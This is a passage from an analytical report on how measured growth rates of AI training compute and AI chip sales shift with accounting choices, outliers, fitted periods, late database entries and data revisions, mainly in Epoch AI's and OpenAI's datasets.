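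Joining two endpoints is only a rough check, because OpenAI's published doubling time of 3.4 months comes from a line fitted to all 15 of its systems. Epoch AI's table includes all of them except the speech recognizer Deep Speech 2. A log-linear fit to those 14 systems, using the largest entry where a paper has several, gives 0.79 OOM/year. This is 6.1x/year, or a doubling every 4.6 months, compared with OpenAI's 11.5x/year.

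To see how much of this difference comes from the games, one can raise AlphaGo Zero's entry by a factor of 320, back to the 2021 figure. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned in the same way, so its entry needs a similar correction. The fitted doubling time returns to 3.4 months if the same factor applies to AlphaZero, and to 3.5 months if half that factor does. The treatment of these two programs therefore seems to explain nearly all of the gap between OpenAI's fit and a fit to the same systems today.

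### Searches and repeated runs

Developers usually train many versions of a model before settling on one. Epoch AI's guide recommends leaving these earlier runs out, partly because papers seldom report them and partly because someone who wants to reproduce the model needs only the final design. The dataset that Sevilla and colleagues used also covers only the final training run.

This rule is harder to apply when the method is a search for a design. In 2016, Google researchers used a program to design image classifiers and trained 12,800 candidates to see which worked best. OpenAI estimated the compute for all of them at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP by counting operations, and somewhat higher based on the hardware used. A single candidate took about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI lists 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so its figure evidently includes the whole search.

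That makes it hard to compare with the AlphaGo Zero entry. Both systems needed a large amount of computation besides the training of the final network. Epoch AI's table appears to include it for the design search and exclude it for AlphaGo Zero, with the result that the design search ranks above AlphaGo Zero. If the table excluded it for both, the search's entry would fall by a factor of up to 12,800. (The final classifier may have trained for longer than the candidates did.)

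OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, shows the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI kept changing the program during many months of training and carried over what it had learned each time. OpenAI later trained a version from scratch with the final design. Epoch AI lists the original at 6.7 × 10²² FLOP and the rerun at 1.3 × 10²², so developing the system took about five times as much compute as reproducing it.

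### Reinforcement learning in language models

The question of whether to count the compute used to generate AlphaGo Zero's games also applies to reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, these models train on their own attempts at problems, and generating those attempts takes forward passes, just as playing Go did.

How much this matters depends on the ratio

generation ÷ updates = s ÷ (3r)

where s is the number of forward passes needed to produce one position or token, and r is the average number of times the network trains on it. The 3 is there because an update costs three times as much as a forward pass. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 forward passes per move and trained on each position about 1.1 times, which gives the ratio of about 490.

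Leaving out generation makes little difference when s is small and r is large. OpenAI's calculation for DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, counts five million updates on 32 examples each but not the compute used to play the games. If DQN made one move per update, s is 1 and r is 32, so including play would have added about 1% to the total.

When a language model trains once on everything it writes, generating the text adds a third to the compute used for the updates. For a model with N parameters, each token takes 2N floating-point operations to write and 6N to train on, for a total of 8N. If the developer discards nine attempts out of ten, each token used in training takes 20N operations to generate, and the total rises to 26N, more than four times the compute for the update alone. Generation also takes 20N operations per token if a model with ten times as many parameters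 writes the training data and none of it is discarded.

So far, the effect on listed reasoning models is small. Here are three that their developers built on earlier models:

| Earlier model | Training compute (FLOP) | Reasoning model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | QwQ-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | EXAONE Deep 32B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

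R1's additional training raised its total training compute by about 18%. If that increase covers only model updates, and DeepSeek trained on every attempt once, then including the compute used for generating those attempts would add 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 5% of R1's total. For QwQ-32B, the additional training either took less than about 3% of the total, which is too little to show after rounding, or is missing from the entry.

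The definition of training compute will matter more if developers come to use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, as Epoch AI thinks they could. If the updates in the two stages take the same amount of compute, including generation raises the total by 17% when the developer trains on every attempt, but makes it 2.7 times as high when the developer trains on one in ten. A 2.7-fold error is larger than the average error of estimates from benchmark scores, and outsiders rarely know how many attempts a developer discards.

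The documentation doesn't make clear whether generation counts as training compute. According to the *Records* page, Epoch AI calculates training compute from "GPU-hours or backpropagation gradient updates". These methods give similar results for ordinary pre-training, where the chips spend nearly all their time on updates. In reinforcement learning, counting gradient updates leaves out generation, while GPU-hours include it if the developer reports the hours of all the chips involved.

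The published calculations for AlphaStar start from chip time, which probably includes some of the chips that chose its moves during play. This may be why AlphaStar now appears to have used 170 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas Lyzhov had estimated that the two systems used about the same amount. Two staff members could follow the documentation correctly and still enter figures that measure different things.

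### Fine-tuning and base models

Developers often start from a finished model, called the base model, and fine-tune it by training it further for a narrower purpose. Epoch AI's documentation describes the treatment of these models in two places, with different wording:

| Page | Pre-training and base models | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| *Records*, training compute | Pre-training counts, with no mention of base models | Counts towards the total |
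| *Records*, training time | A previously published base model's time doesn't count | All phases count, including reinforcement learning |
| *Estimation*, training compute | Both count towards the total | Recorded in a separate column |

The *Estimation* page is ambiguous about whether the separate fine-tuning column is part of the total or an addition to it. The *Records* page defines the total as "pretrain + finetune", which suggests that the column is part of it. The entry for R1 also supports this reading, since it would be the same as V3's if fine-tuning didn't count. The column has values for only 260 of the 3,731 models, although 709 have a named base model, so users can't subtract fine-tuning from most totals.

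Checking a compute figure against the hardware can mislead when a model was fine-tuned from a published base, because the compute field includes the base's pre-training but the training time field does not. Multiplying the listed time by the number of chips and their speed would give only the compute for the later stage. For a model like R1, that would leave out most of the total.

Including the base model's compute makes sense when describing a single model, because a fine-tuned model's abilities come mostly from pre-training. In a trend, however, this counts the same training run more than once. Google trained PaLM in 2022 with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then built U-PaLM, Flan-PaLM and Minerva from it. At the end of October 2022, these four models, which share one pre-training run, were among the five largest in Epoch AI's table. The fifth was an older model, FLAN 137B.

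Repeated entries can lower a fitted growth rate, since each new version adds a later data point with nearly the same compute. They also make the sample look larger than it is. An ordinary regression treats the four PaLM models as independent observations, but if Epoch AI revised its estimate for PaLM's pre-training, the estimates for all four would change together. When Epoch AI projected the number of models above various compute thresholds, it based the projection on models with their own training run, which avoids this problem.

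### Number formats

Although chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, Epoch AI counts an operation on 16-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers. It also counts whole-number operations for some older models that used them instead of floating-point operations. OpenAI also ignored precision in 2018 and acknowledged that this made "FLOP" a slight misnomer.

Without an adjustment for numerical precision, the same chips can produce very different compute totals. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay on the limits of scaling, estimates that the largest models pre-trained in 2024, on about 100,000 H100 chips, took around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the same chips could have performed about twice as many operations in the same time. The trend would then show about twice as much training compute, even though the developer would have paid no more for hardware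 and the operations would have been less precise.

Operation counting avoids part of this problem. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, but its parameter and token counts give the same compute as they would for a 16-bit run. An estimate from hardware requires knowing the format, and a wrong guess is an ordinary measurement error, though it can be large. In Epoch AI's guide, the average peak speed of the hardware in 2018 papers is almost 12 times as high for 16-bit numbers as for 32-bit numbers.

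The number format can also change a growth rate. *Slowdown After 2028* compares the chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with a data center in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI was due to use in 2026. At 16-bit speeds, the newer system is about 160 times as fast, or 3.6x/year growth. GPT-4's A100 chips have no faster mode for 8-bit floating-point numbers, but the Blackwell chips in Abilene run about twice as fast with them. If developers switch to 8-bit training there, the same hardware comparison gives a 320-fold increase, or 4.2x/year.

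## How start dates, outliers and single entries move the fitted rate

Across 14 of the systems OpenAI analyzed, adding the self-play games back to the entries for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero shortens the fitted doubling time from 4.6 months to 3.4. How far a correction moves the growth rate depends on the size of the correction, the model's release date and the number of years in the fit.

### The effect of one entry

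The slope of a log-linear fit is

b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ S, with S = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is a model's release date, yᵢ is the logarithm of its compute, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages. Suppose a tracker changes the log compute of model k by δ. The average ȳ changes too, but this has no effect on the slope because the differences tᵢ − t̄ add up to zero. That leaves

change in b = δ × (tₖ − t̄) ÷ S

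Equivalently, if an entry changes by a factor F, the growth rate changes by F raised to the power (tₖ − t̄) ÷ S.

If ten models are released a year apart, all exactly on a trend of 4.5x/year, the last model is 4.5 years from the average date and S, the sum of squared distances from that date, is 82.5. Tripling the last model's compute estimate raises its base-10 logarithm by 0.477. This adds 0.477 × 4.5 ÷ 82.5 = 0.026 OOM/year to the fitted rate, which rises to 4.8x/year. With only five models, the last is 2 years from the average date and S is 10, so the same correction adds 0.095 OOM/year and the rate rises to 5.6x/year.

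| Models, one a year | Fitted rate after tripling the last entry | Increase in a forecast for five years after the last model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6x/year | 5.8-fold |
| 10 | 4.8x/year | 2.0-fold |
| 20 | 4.6x/year | 1.3-fold |

Correcting the entry changes the forecasts by more than the rates because it also raises the whole fitted line, and because the steeper slope compounds over time. When the line is fitted to five models, the forecast changes by more than the entry did.

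Errors in entries near the middle of the date range hardly change the fitted rate. In the ten-model example, tripling the fifth entry lowers the rate from 4.50x to 4.47x/year. The same pattern appears in the five language models from GPT-3 to Grok 4 that illustrated the log-linear fit. GPT-4 came out only 0.14 years after their average date. Its "Speculative" label allows an error of 1.5 orders of magnitude either way, but moving the entry to either end of that range changes the fitted rate only from 4.4x to 4.2x or 4.5x/year. Tripling the entry for Grok 4, the latest model, is a much smaller correction but raises the rate to 5.3x/year.

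A single error changes the slope less when the list of models is longer. If ten models came out at each date instead of one, S would be ten times as large, and one correction would change the slope by a tenth as much. In a regression on several hundred notable models, no single entry moves the slope much. Single errors matter most in fits to a few years or a few models, which are also the fits people use to look for recent changes.

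### Errors that many entries share

When many entries are wrong, their effects on the slope add up to the slope of a line fitted to the errors. If every entry is double its true value, that line is flat and the growth rate is correct. But if the errors grow from zero to a factor of two over the nine years of the ten-model example, the fitted rate is 4.9x/year instead of 4.5x/year.

The errors may well change over time, because Epoch AI mostly uses benchmark imputation for recent models from secretive developers, and five of the seven estimates in its own test of the method were too high. If the last five of the ten entries were all double their true values, the fitted rate would be 5.0x/year.

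The published intervals don't include errors of this kind. Sevilla and colleagues did add random errors of up to a factor of two, which matched the differences they found when they estimated a few models by two methods. But they drew each model's error separately, so an overestimate for one tends to cancel an underestimate for another.

For about 100 models spread evenly over 12 years, independent errors of that size typically change the growth rate by about 1%. A shared error that grows to a factor of two over the same period changes it by 6%, such as from 4.4x to 4.7x/year. Adding more models reduces the effect of independent errors but not of the shared error. Resampling doesn't help with the shared error either, because every sample comes from the same biased list. A researcher could include shared errors by drawing one factor for all the imputed models in each round.

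### The same outlier at the end and at the start

A model far above the trend steepens the fitted line if it's near the end of the period and flattens the line if it's near the start. In the ten-model example, raising the last entry tenfold gives a fitted rate of 5.1x/year, and raising the first entry tenfold gives 4.0x/year.

The two largest AlphaGo models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, each used over ten times as much compute as any model before them, according to Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models*, which counts the self-play games. Both came out in 2017, near the end of the period that OpenAI analyzed in 2018, so they made growth look faster in that analysis. In Lyzhov's analysis three years later, they were at or before the start of the period and made it look as if growth had stalled.

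Lyzhov compared only the largest training runs, so the result could depend on a single entry. The mix-up over AlphaStar's chips and boards did not affect the argument, because AlphaStar had not held the record at either value. But a commenter on Lyzhov's post cited the much higher forum estimate of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have put growth roughly on trend. With that figure, the record would have risen about elevenfold in the 15 months after AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 4.3 months. Lyzhov thought the estimate was mistaken.

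Two published figures support Lyzhov's observation about the record. OpenAI calculated a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Lohn and Musser gave a 600,000-fold increase from a 2012 model to one of the largest models of 2020. If both started from AlexNet, the record only doubled between AlphaGo Zero and the 2020 model.

Compute grew 2.7x/year from AlphaGo Zero, counting its self-play games, to Grok 4, and 4.2x/year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The first rate is lower because it covers two and a half extra years in which the compute record barely moved. GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but that doesn't show that growth had stopped.

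Sevilla and colleagues objected to Lyzhov's analysis, as they had to OpenAI's, that it used too few models and assumed a single trend. Their own results show how misleading a single line can be:

| Period | Models | Growth rate | Compute on the fitted line, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 9.5x/year | 1 × 10¹⁶ to 1 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 6.3x/year | 5 × 10¹⁹ to 1 × 10²³ FLOP |
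| Whole period | 93 | 4.3x/year | 8 × 10¹⁶ to 7 × 10²² FLOP |

The fitted rate for the whole period is lower than the rate for either part because the second line starts at a twentieth of the level where the first one ends. A few very large game-playing systems pulled up the end of the first line, while the second period has many ordinary models. The drop in the fitted rate from 9.5x to 4.3x per year therefore greatly overstates how much growth slowed after 2017.

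Outliers also change which other models count as record-setting. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to seven record-setting models from 2016 to 2022. Leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero increased the number to nine, because models that had fallen short of those two now set records. The fitted rate rose only from 2.7x to 3.0x/year, but the upper end of the interval fell from about 40x to 4x/year.

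### Testing for a slowdown

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, tested for a slowdown with more recent data from Epoch AI. Lohn kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, and compared a straight line with a kinked one, whose slope changes at some date. The kinked line fitted far better and showed slower growth after the kink.

A kinked line always fits at least as well as a straight one because it has more numbers to adjust. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by scoring each line on its remaining error plus a penalty for every adjustable number. A lower score is better. Lohn treats a difference below 2 as insignificant and one between 5 and 10 as strong evidence. The kinked line's score was lower by 32.

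Epoch AI objected that Lohn's rule for choosing models is sensitive to outliers. The rule may also have flattened the later part of the trend. Once AlphaGo Zero held the record at over 10²³ FLOP, a new model needed more than 10²² FLOP to qualify, and that threshold stayed fixed until another model broke the record.

Even so, Epoch AI found a slowdown with its own list, the running top 10 from 2010 to May 2024. It compared a straight line with a kinked one and with a line that can also jump up or down at the break. The computer chose the break date that gave the best score, as long as each side had at least ten models. Epoch AI ran the test with and without the two AlphaGo models:

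| AlphaGo Master and Zero | Shape | BIC compared with a straight line | Best break date | Growth after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Kink | −37.9 | January 2018 | 3.3x/year (2.8–4.1) |
| Included | Jump | −44.2 | June 2018 | 4.35x/year (3.7–5.3) |
| Excluded | Kink | −20.9 | January 2018 | 4.2x/year (3.6–4.9) |
| Excluded | Jump | −19.2 | August 2018 | 4.8x/year (3.8–6.0) |

Both broken lines fit better than the straight one in all 1,000 random resamples, with or without the AlphaGo models. Epoch AI prefers the kinked line fitted without those models, which it left out because it considers such self-play systems unusual examples of machine learning. It summarizes recent frontier growth as about 4x/year.

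Leaving out the two very large models from 2017 barely changes the rate for a single straight line, from 5.26x to 5.30x/year, because 2017 is close to the middle of the period. It matters much more if the line has a kink near 2018. The two parts of the line have to meet, and the two models, which come just before the break, pull the meeting point up. The later part then rises less to reach the models of 2023 and 2024, so its slope is lower. If the line can jump at the break, the later part can start lower, and its rate is 4.35x instead of 3.3x/year.

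When the AlphaGo models are included, the jump scores better than the kink by 6.3 in Epoch AI's own results, which is strong evidence on Lohn's scale. Epoch AI also calls the jump the preferred shape in a footnote, although its main text calls the 3.3x/year kink the best fit. Without the AlphaGo models, the kink scores better by only 1.7, too little to choose between the two. The better-scoring shape gives 4.35x/year with the AlphaGo models and 4.2x/year without them. The low figure of 3.3x/year comes from including the outliers and using the kink, which fits them poorly.

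A second check gives weaker support for a break. Epoch AI repeatedly fitted each shape to nine-tenths of the models and measured how well it predicted the rest. With the AlphaGo models included, the average squared error was 0.74 for the straight line, 0.63 for the kink and 0.60 for the jump. Without them, the errors were 0.53, 0.51 and 0.54, respectively. Much of the apparent advantage of a broken line in this test seems to come from the two AlphaGo models.

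The test must also account for uncertainty about the break date. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures AI systems' judgment about research experiments, chooses the break date again in every resample. Its interval for the doubling time after the break is narrower when the date is fixed in advance. Picking 2018 by looking at the graph and then fitting a line from there makes the interval too narrow for the same reason. In Epoch AI's resamples, the break date ranged from October 2016 to August 2019 for its preferred fit.

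Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that early deep learning experiments used much less compute than was available, so developers could scale up quickly on small clusters. Growth past about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware. The small early models in a running top 10 may also make the first part of the trend look too steep.

Lohn attributed the slowdown to rising costs and diminishing returns, and pointed to the growing gaps between OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-2 came about 250 days after the first GPT, GPT-3 about 500 days after that, and GPT-4 another 1,000 days later. If the gaps had kept doubling, the next would have been about 2,000 days, but GPT-5 came out after fewer than 900. It also very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so the time between numbered releases is a poor guide to growth in training compute.

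### Growth rates by period

These are some of the rates that different periods and lists give:

| Models | Period | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, by the 2022 rule | 2016 to early 2022 | 2.3x/year (95%: 1.6–3.0) |
| Notable | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2x/year (90%: 2.7–3.8) |
| Frontier | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9x/year (90%: 5.9–8.0) |
| Notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x/year (90%: 1.5–11.8) |
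| OpenAI's flagship GPT models | Five models | 10.9x/year (90%: 4.0–62.6) |

Extending the data from June 2020 to May 2024 raised the fitted rate since 2010 to 4.1x/year for notable models and lowered it to 5.3x/year for frontier models. Both rates are outside the intervals for the periods ending in June 2020. The four extra years of data could therefore have supported a claim of acceleration or slowdown, depending on the list of models.

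For notable models, Epoch AI's test for a break in the growth rate is inconclusive. A kinked line gives growth of 5.6x/year after the end of 2018, but it beat a straight line in only 42% of resamples. The interval for the recent rate runs from 3.9x to over 100,000x/year, because the break falls so late in some resamples that the last segment covers only a few months.

A shorter period makes the interval much wider. The standard error of a slope is s ÷ √S, where s is the typical distance of models from the line and S is the sum of the squared distances of their release dates from the mean date. If models come out at a steady pace, S grows with the cube of the number of years, so halving the period makes the interval nearly three times as wide. The fit from February 2022 covers less than a sixth of the period since 2010, and its interval is about nine times as wide as the one for the full period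 on a logarithmic scale, so it is consistent with almost any claim about a recent change.

Growth rates measured over a single year are even less reliable. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the median training compute of notable models in successive years. The median rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 and 1.35-fold from 2024 to 2025. The paper attributes the first increase to the arrival of large language models and uses the second as its estimate of annual growth. But both increases depend on the 2024 median. If that median were five times lower, they would be 9.6-fold and 6.7-fold. Over the two years together, the median grew 8x per year regardless of the 2024 value. Even that rate is unreliable, since many of the largest models of 2025 have no compute estimate.

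The start date also affects the fitted rate for other input trends. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* found that costs grew by 0.51 OOM/year (3.2x) from 2009 to 2022 but by only 0.2 OOM/year (1.6x) from late 2015. Epoch AI's dashboard shows that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x/year since 2024, but it grew about 6x in 2023, so including that year would give a higher rate.

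Across all these choices, the frontier grew more slowly after about 2018 than before. Every version of the break test gives a rate between 3.3x and 4.8x/year after the break, well below the 6.9x from data before GPT-3. A broken line fits better than a straight one for every list from the top 5 to the top 20. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted frontier models from 2018 onward and got 4.2x/year, with 80% of resamples between 3.7x and 4.6x. Starting in 2017 or 2019 gave similar results.

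Grok 4 came out a year after the data in the 2024 analysis ended, so it is an independent check. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4.2x/year gives about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025, close to the 5 × 10²⁶ estimated for Grok 4. A rate of 6.9x/year gives 6 × 10²⁷, and 3.3x/year gives 1.4 × 10²⁶. The check relies on one model and would change if someone disclosed a larger run from that time, but it counts against both a return to the earlier pace and the 3.3x fit. The current figure of 5x/year since 2020, with an interval from 4x to 6x, covers only language models and is compatible with this result.

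The date of the slowdown is much less certain, and so is whether growth slowed smoothly or dropped and then resumed. Without the AlphaGo models, the fit that allows a jump puts the break anywhere from September 2014 to June 2020. A slowdown that began after Grok 4 would be even harder to detect, because Epoch AI's test needs at least ten frontier models after the break. For a break in late 2025, the test would need compute estimates for models whose developers have mostly not disclosed how much compute they used.

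## How changes in data collection alter the series

Any test for a recent slowdown also depends on how soon new models reach the database. According to Epoch AI's documentation, staff follow the news, the main developers' releases and benchmark results, and aim to add the most prominent models within days, though less prominent ones can take months. Staff find older models through literature reviews, histories of the field, the bibliographies of notable papers, other researchers' datasets, and suggestions from contributors.

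Some models join the notable list late because they didn't meet its criteria at first. A paper can pass 5,000 citations years after it came out. A state-of-the-art result normally counts only on a recognized benchmark, and a benchmark can become recognized by reaching 100 citations. When an old model qualifies, it appears on the graph at its original release date.

Epoch AI considers its coverage most thorough for language and vision models released since 2018, fair for those from 2010 to 2018, and sparse for anything earlier. In June 2026 the database held 1,801 language models released since 2018 and 131 from 2010 to 2018. Much of that difference reflects growth in the field, but there are also more models left to find from the early years.

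### Late entries and the recent slope

Databases add large, famous models first, so the last few months of any version of the data contain too few small ones. This makes the trend line too high at its recent end and its slope too steep.

Suppose that average compute grows 4.4x/year, that models scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM, and that developers release 100 models a year. A tracker fits a line to the last two years, but the smaller half of the models from the last six months hasn't arrived yet. The list has 150 models from the first 18 months and 25 from the last six. Those 25 are the larger half of their group, so they average about 1.2 OOM above the trend. They also lie 0.86 years after the average date, and the squared distances from that date add up to 50.1. The error in the slope is

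25 × 1.2 × 0.86 ÷ 50.1 = 0.51 OOM/year

which makes growth of 4.4x/year look like 14x/year. The same gap matters much less in a longer fit:

| Period fitted | True growth rate | Growth rate with the late models missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.4x/year | 14x/year |
| 5 years | 4.4x/year | 5.3x/year |
| 15 years | 4.4x/year | 4.5x/year |

Adding the missing models brings the two-year rate back down to 4.4x/year. Anyone comparing the two versions of the dataset would see what looks like a sharp slowdown, even though the models developers had released were the same. Leaving the last six months of data out of the fit would avoid the problem in this example.

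A running top 5 or top 10 is much less sensitive to late entries because it includes only the largest models. The notable list also has an error in the opposite direction, because many of the largest recent models have no compute estimate. For 2025, this second error is probably the larger of the two, because so few of the leading companies' models are on the list.

### Backfill and the older years

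Sevilla and colleagues had compute estimates for 98 notable models in 2022, and Epoch AI had them for 333 in 2024. New releases explain only part of the increase. Epoch AI's page on the trend since 2010 now lists about 250 models from the period Sevilla and colleagues covered, and about 390 up to May 2024, when the 2024 analysis ended.

A log-linear fit to the 250 models gives growth of about 3.7x/year for the period ending in February 2022. Sevilla and colleagues originally estimated 4.4x/year for the same period, with a 95% interval from 3.8x to 5.3x, so the new estimate is just below their interval.

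Most of the models Epoch AI added were apparently small for their time, especially those from later years. The line through today's entries rises from about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in September 2012 to about 4 × 10²¹ in February 2022, while Sevilla and colleagues' line for the same period rose from 8 × 10¹⁶ to about 7 × 10²². The new line is about a quarter as high at the start but only about a twentieth as high at the end. The changed criteria for notability and the re-estimated entries will have contributed to the difference, but correcting a few values can't move a line through 250 models that far.

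Sevilla and colleagues had warned about this case, in which less-cited papers with smaller experiments are added mostly for recent years. More backfill could still raise the growth rate again. If Epoch AI next fills in the years before 2018, where its coverage is weaker, and the new entries are also small, they will lower the start of the trend line and make it steeper.

### Two growth rates on one page

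A published chart also reflects the data available when it was made, and a single page can mix figures from different versions. For example, Epoch AI's page on the trend since 2010 gives 4.4x/year in its opening sentence and 4.7x/year in its table of results.

Epoch AI probably updated the growth rate in the page's opening sentence to 4.4x/year but left the older figure, 4.7x/year, in the description of the regression. That description mentions 428 models from a database of "over 2700", but the page lists about 440, the last from September 2025, when the database already held over 3,000. A log-linear fit to the listed models gives 4.4x/year, matching the opening sentence.

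Most of the change must come from entries for earlier years that Epoch AI added, removed or re-estimated between the two vintages. Excluding the 17 newest models, from March 2025 onward, gives a fit of 4.3x/year, which is even further from 4.7x.

### What the changelog records

Readers can't look up which entries those were. Epoch AI updates the downloadable file daily, but its public changelog for the model database has only three entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025. They cover matters such as the definition of the confidence labels, the order of the columns and a formula for power draw, and none records a change to a model's compute.

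Epoch AI has published different training compute estimates for the same models. Its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5, while its page on the trend since 2010 gives 2.1 × 10²⁶, more than three times as much. The higher figure is more plausible because it falls within the range that Epoch AI calculated from the chips OpenAI probably used. The two lists also differ on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10²⁵ and 2.7 × 10²⁵) and Inflection-2.5 (1.0 × 10²⁵ and 8.0 × 10²⁴). The values are undated, so readers can't be sure which replaced which.

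Neither the changelog nor the documentation on inclusion links to dated copies of the file. Croushore and Stark had to assemble old vintages of American economic statistics themselves, and anyone studying revisions to AI data has to do something similar. Papers preserve some of the evidence, but only the entries they used, as they stood on the day they were downloaded. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, for example, came with its data and code, from when the database had 796 notable models instead of 1,128.

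### Chip sales

Epoch AI keeps better records for its AI chip sales data, with a changelog that includes revised values. The data cover five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, staff estimate the number of chips from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' work and news coverage. They then convert the totals into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their combined peak speed.

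Epoch AI's changelog describes two large revisions from early 2026:

| Date | Chips | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2026 | Google's TPUs | 36% more computing power, 5% more chips, 3% higher total cost | New assumptions about the mix of chip generations and about profit margins |
| 23 March 2026 | Amazon's Trainium2 | From about 2.5 million to 1.4 million chips | Amazon disclosed volumes |

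Epoch AI infers the number of TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them to Google. If Broadcom's profit margin is lower than assumed, each chip sold for less, so the same revenue implies more chips. Epoch AI lowered its assumed margin for the 2023 fiscal year from 65–75% to 55–70%. It also concluded, on advice from experts, that Google had moved to newer chips sooner. Newer chips cost more, which offset the effect of the lower margin, so the estimated number of chips barely changed. They are also faster, so the estimated computing power per chip rose by 29%. The revision would therefore affect a forecast of the TPUs' computing power much more than a forecast of their number.

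Epoch AI had previously based its Trainium2 estimate on what it knew about Project Rainier, a large deployment of these chips. According to a note in the January 2026 sales table, staff were "relatively confident" that shipments exceeded two million in 2024 and 2025. The revised estimate is 30% below two million.

This correction should have had little effect on the growth rate, despite its size. In the January table, Trainium2 made up about 9% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024 and 10% in the third quarter of 2025. If Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 estimate by the same proportion in every quarter, its estimate of total sales fell by about 4% at both ends of the series, and the growth rate stayed almost the same. The changelog doesn't give the new figures by quarter, so the effect could be larger.

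Some revisions barely change the totals. In January, Epoch AI found that its code had used higher Nvidia prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made its estimate of the number of chips too low. But correcting the error gave more H100 and H200 chips than Nvidia had apparently disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total back close to the original estimate.

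### Three headlines about chips

Epoch AI's main growth rate for AI chips has changed twice:

| Growth rate | What it measures | Designers | Fitted period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x/year (90%: 2.2–2.5) | Stock of working chips | Nvidia | 2019 to 2024 |
| 3.3x/year (90%: 2.7–4.1) | Sales per quarter | Five | 2022 to 2025 |
| 2.5x/year | Sales per quarter | Five | 2024 to mid-2026 |

The first rate comes from Epoch AI's estimate of the installed base of Nvidia chips. The second comes from Epoch AI's page on chip production, whose headline is dated 9 January 2026 in an old copy of Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The third comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published in October 2026. Each rate covers a different quantity, set of companies or period, so the rise and then fall from one rate to the next may not mean that growth sped up and then slowed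 down.

The page with the 3.3x rate confusingly describes it as growth in "total available computing capacity", which is a stock, although Epoch AI fitted the line to quarterly sales, which are a flow. The two grow at the same rate only if that rate has been steady for a long time. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed computing power was 2.7 times that of 2024. If the stock at the end of 2024 was 100, companies added 200 in 2025 and 74 in 2024. Only 26 was installed before 2024, so the stock nearly quadrupled that year. If additions then grow 2.5x in 2026, to 500, the stock rises from 300 to 800, or 2.7x. If sales keep growing at 2.5x a year, the stock's growth rate keeps falling towards 2.5x. In November 2026, Epoch AI put annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6x, close to the 2.7x calculated here.

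To separate the effects of scope and period, one can refit the same data in different ways. The table on the page with the 3.3x rate dates from 28 January 2026. It has the new TPU estimates but still the old ones for Trainium2. Log-linear fits to its quarterly totals give these rates:

| Designers | Quarters | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Q1 2022 to Q3 2025 | 3.9x/year |
| Five | Q1 2022 to Q4 2025, which is incomplete | 3.4x/year |
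| Nvidia and Google | Q1 2022 to Q3 2025 | 3.5x/year |
| Five | Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2.7x/year |

The start date affects the growth rate most. With the same data, starting in 2024 instead of 2022 lowers the rate from 3.9x to 2.7x per year. The October 2026 figure is only a little lower, at 2.5x per year, even though it includes later quarters and revised estimates.

A series can also jump when its data start to cover more companies. The data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in the first quarter of 2024, so total sales rise by 73% in that quarter, compared with 30% for Nvidia and Google alone. Epoch AI says the effect on the growth rate is probably minimal because the other three companies made up less than 10% of production then. In the table, they account for about 9% of all the computing power sold up to then, but 25% of that quarter's sales. The quarterly share affects a line fitted to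 quarterly sales, and including the three companies raises the growth rate from 3.5x to 3.9x per year.

The incomplete quarter, by contrast, lowers the growth estimate. Epoch AI's data for the fourth quarter of 2025 end on 26 October for Nvidia and 2 November for Google, so the quarter's total is 60% below the previous quarter's. Treating the quarter as complete gives growth of 3.4x/year, close to the published 3.3x. The match could be a coincidence, because Epoch AI doesn't say whether its fit included the partial quarter, and the published figure is older than the table.

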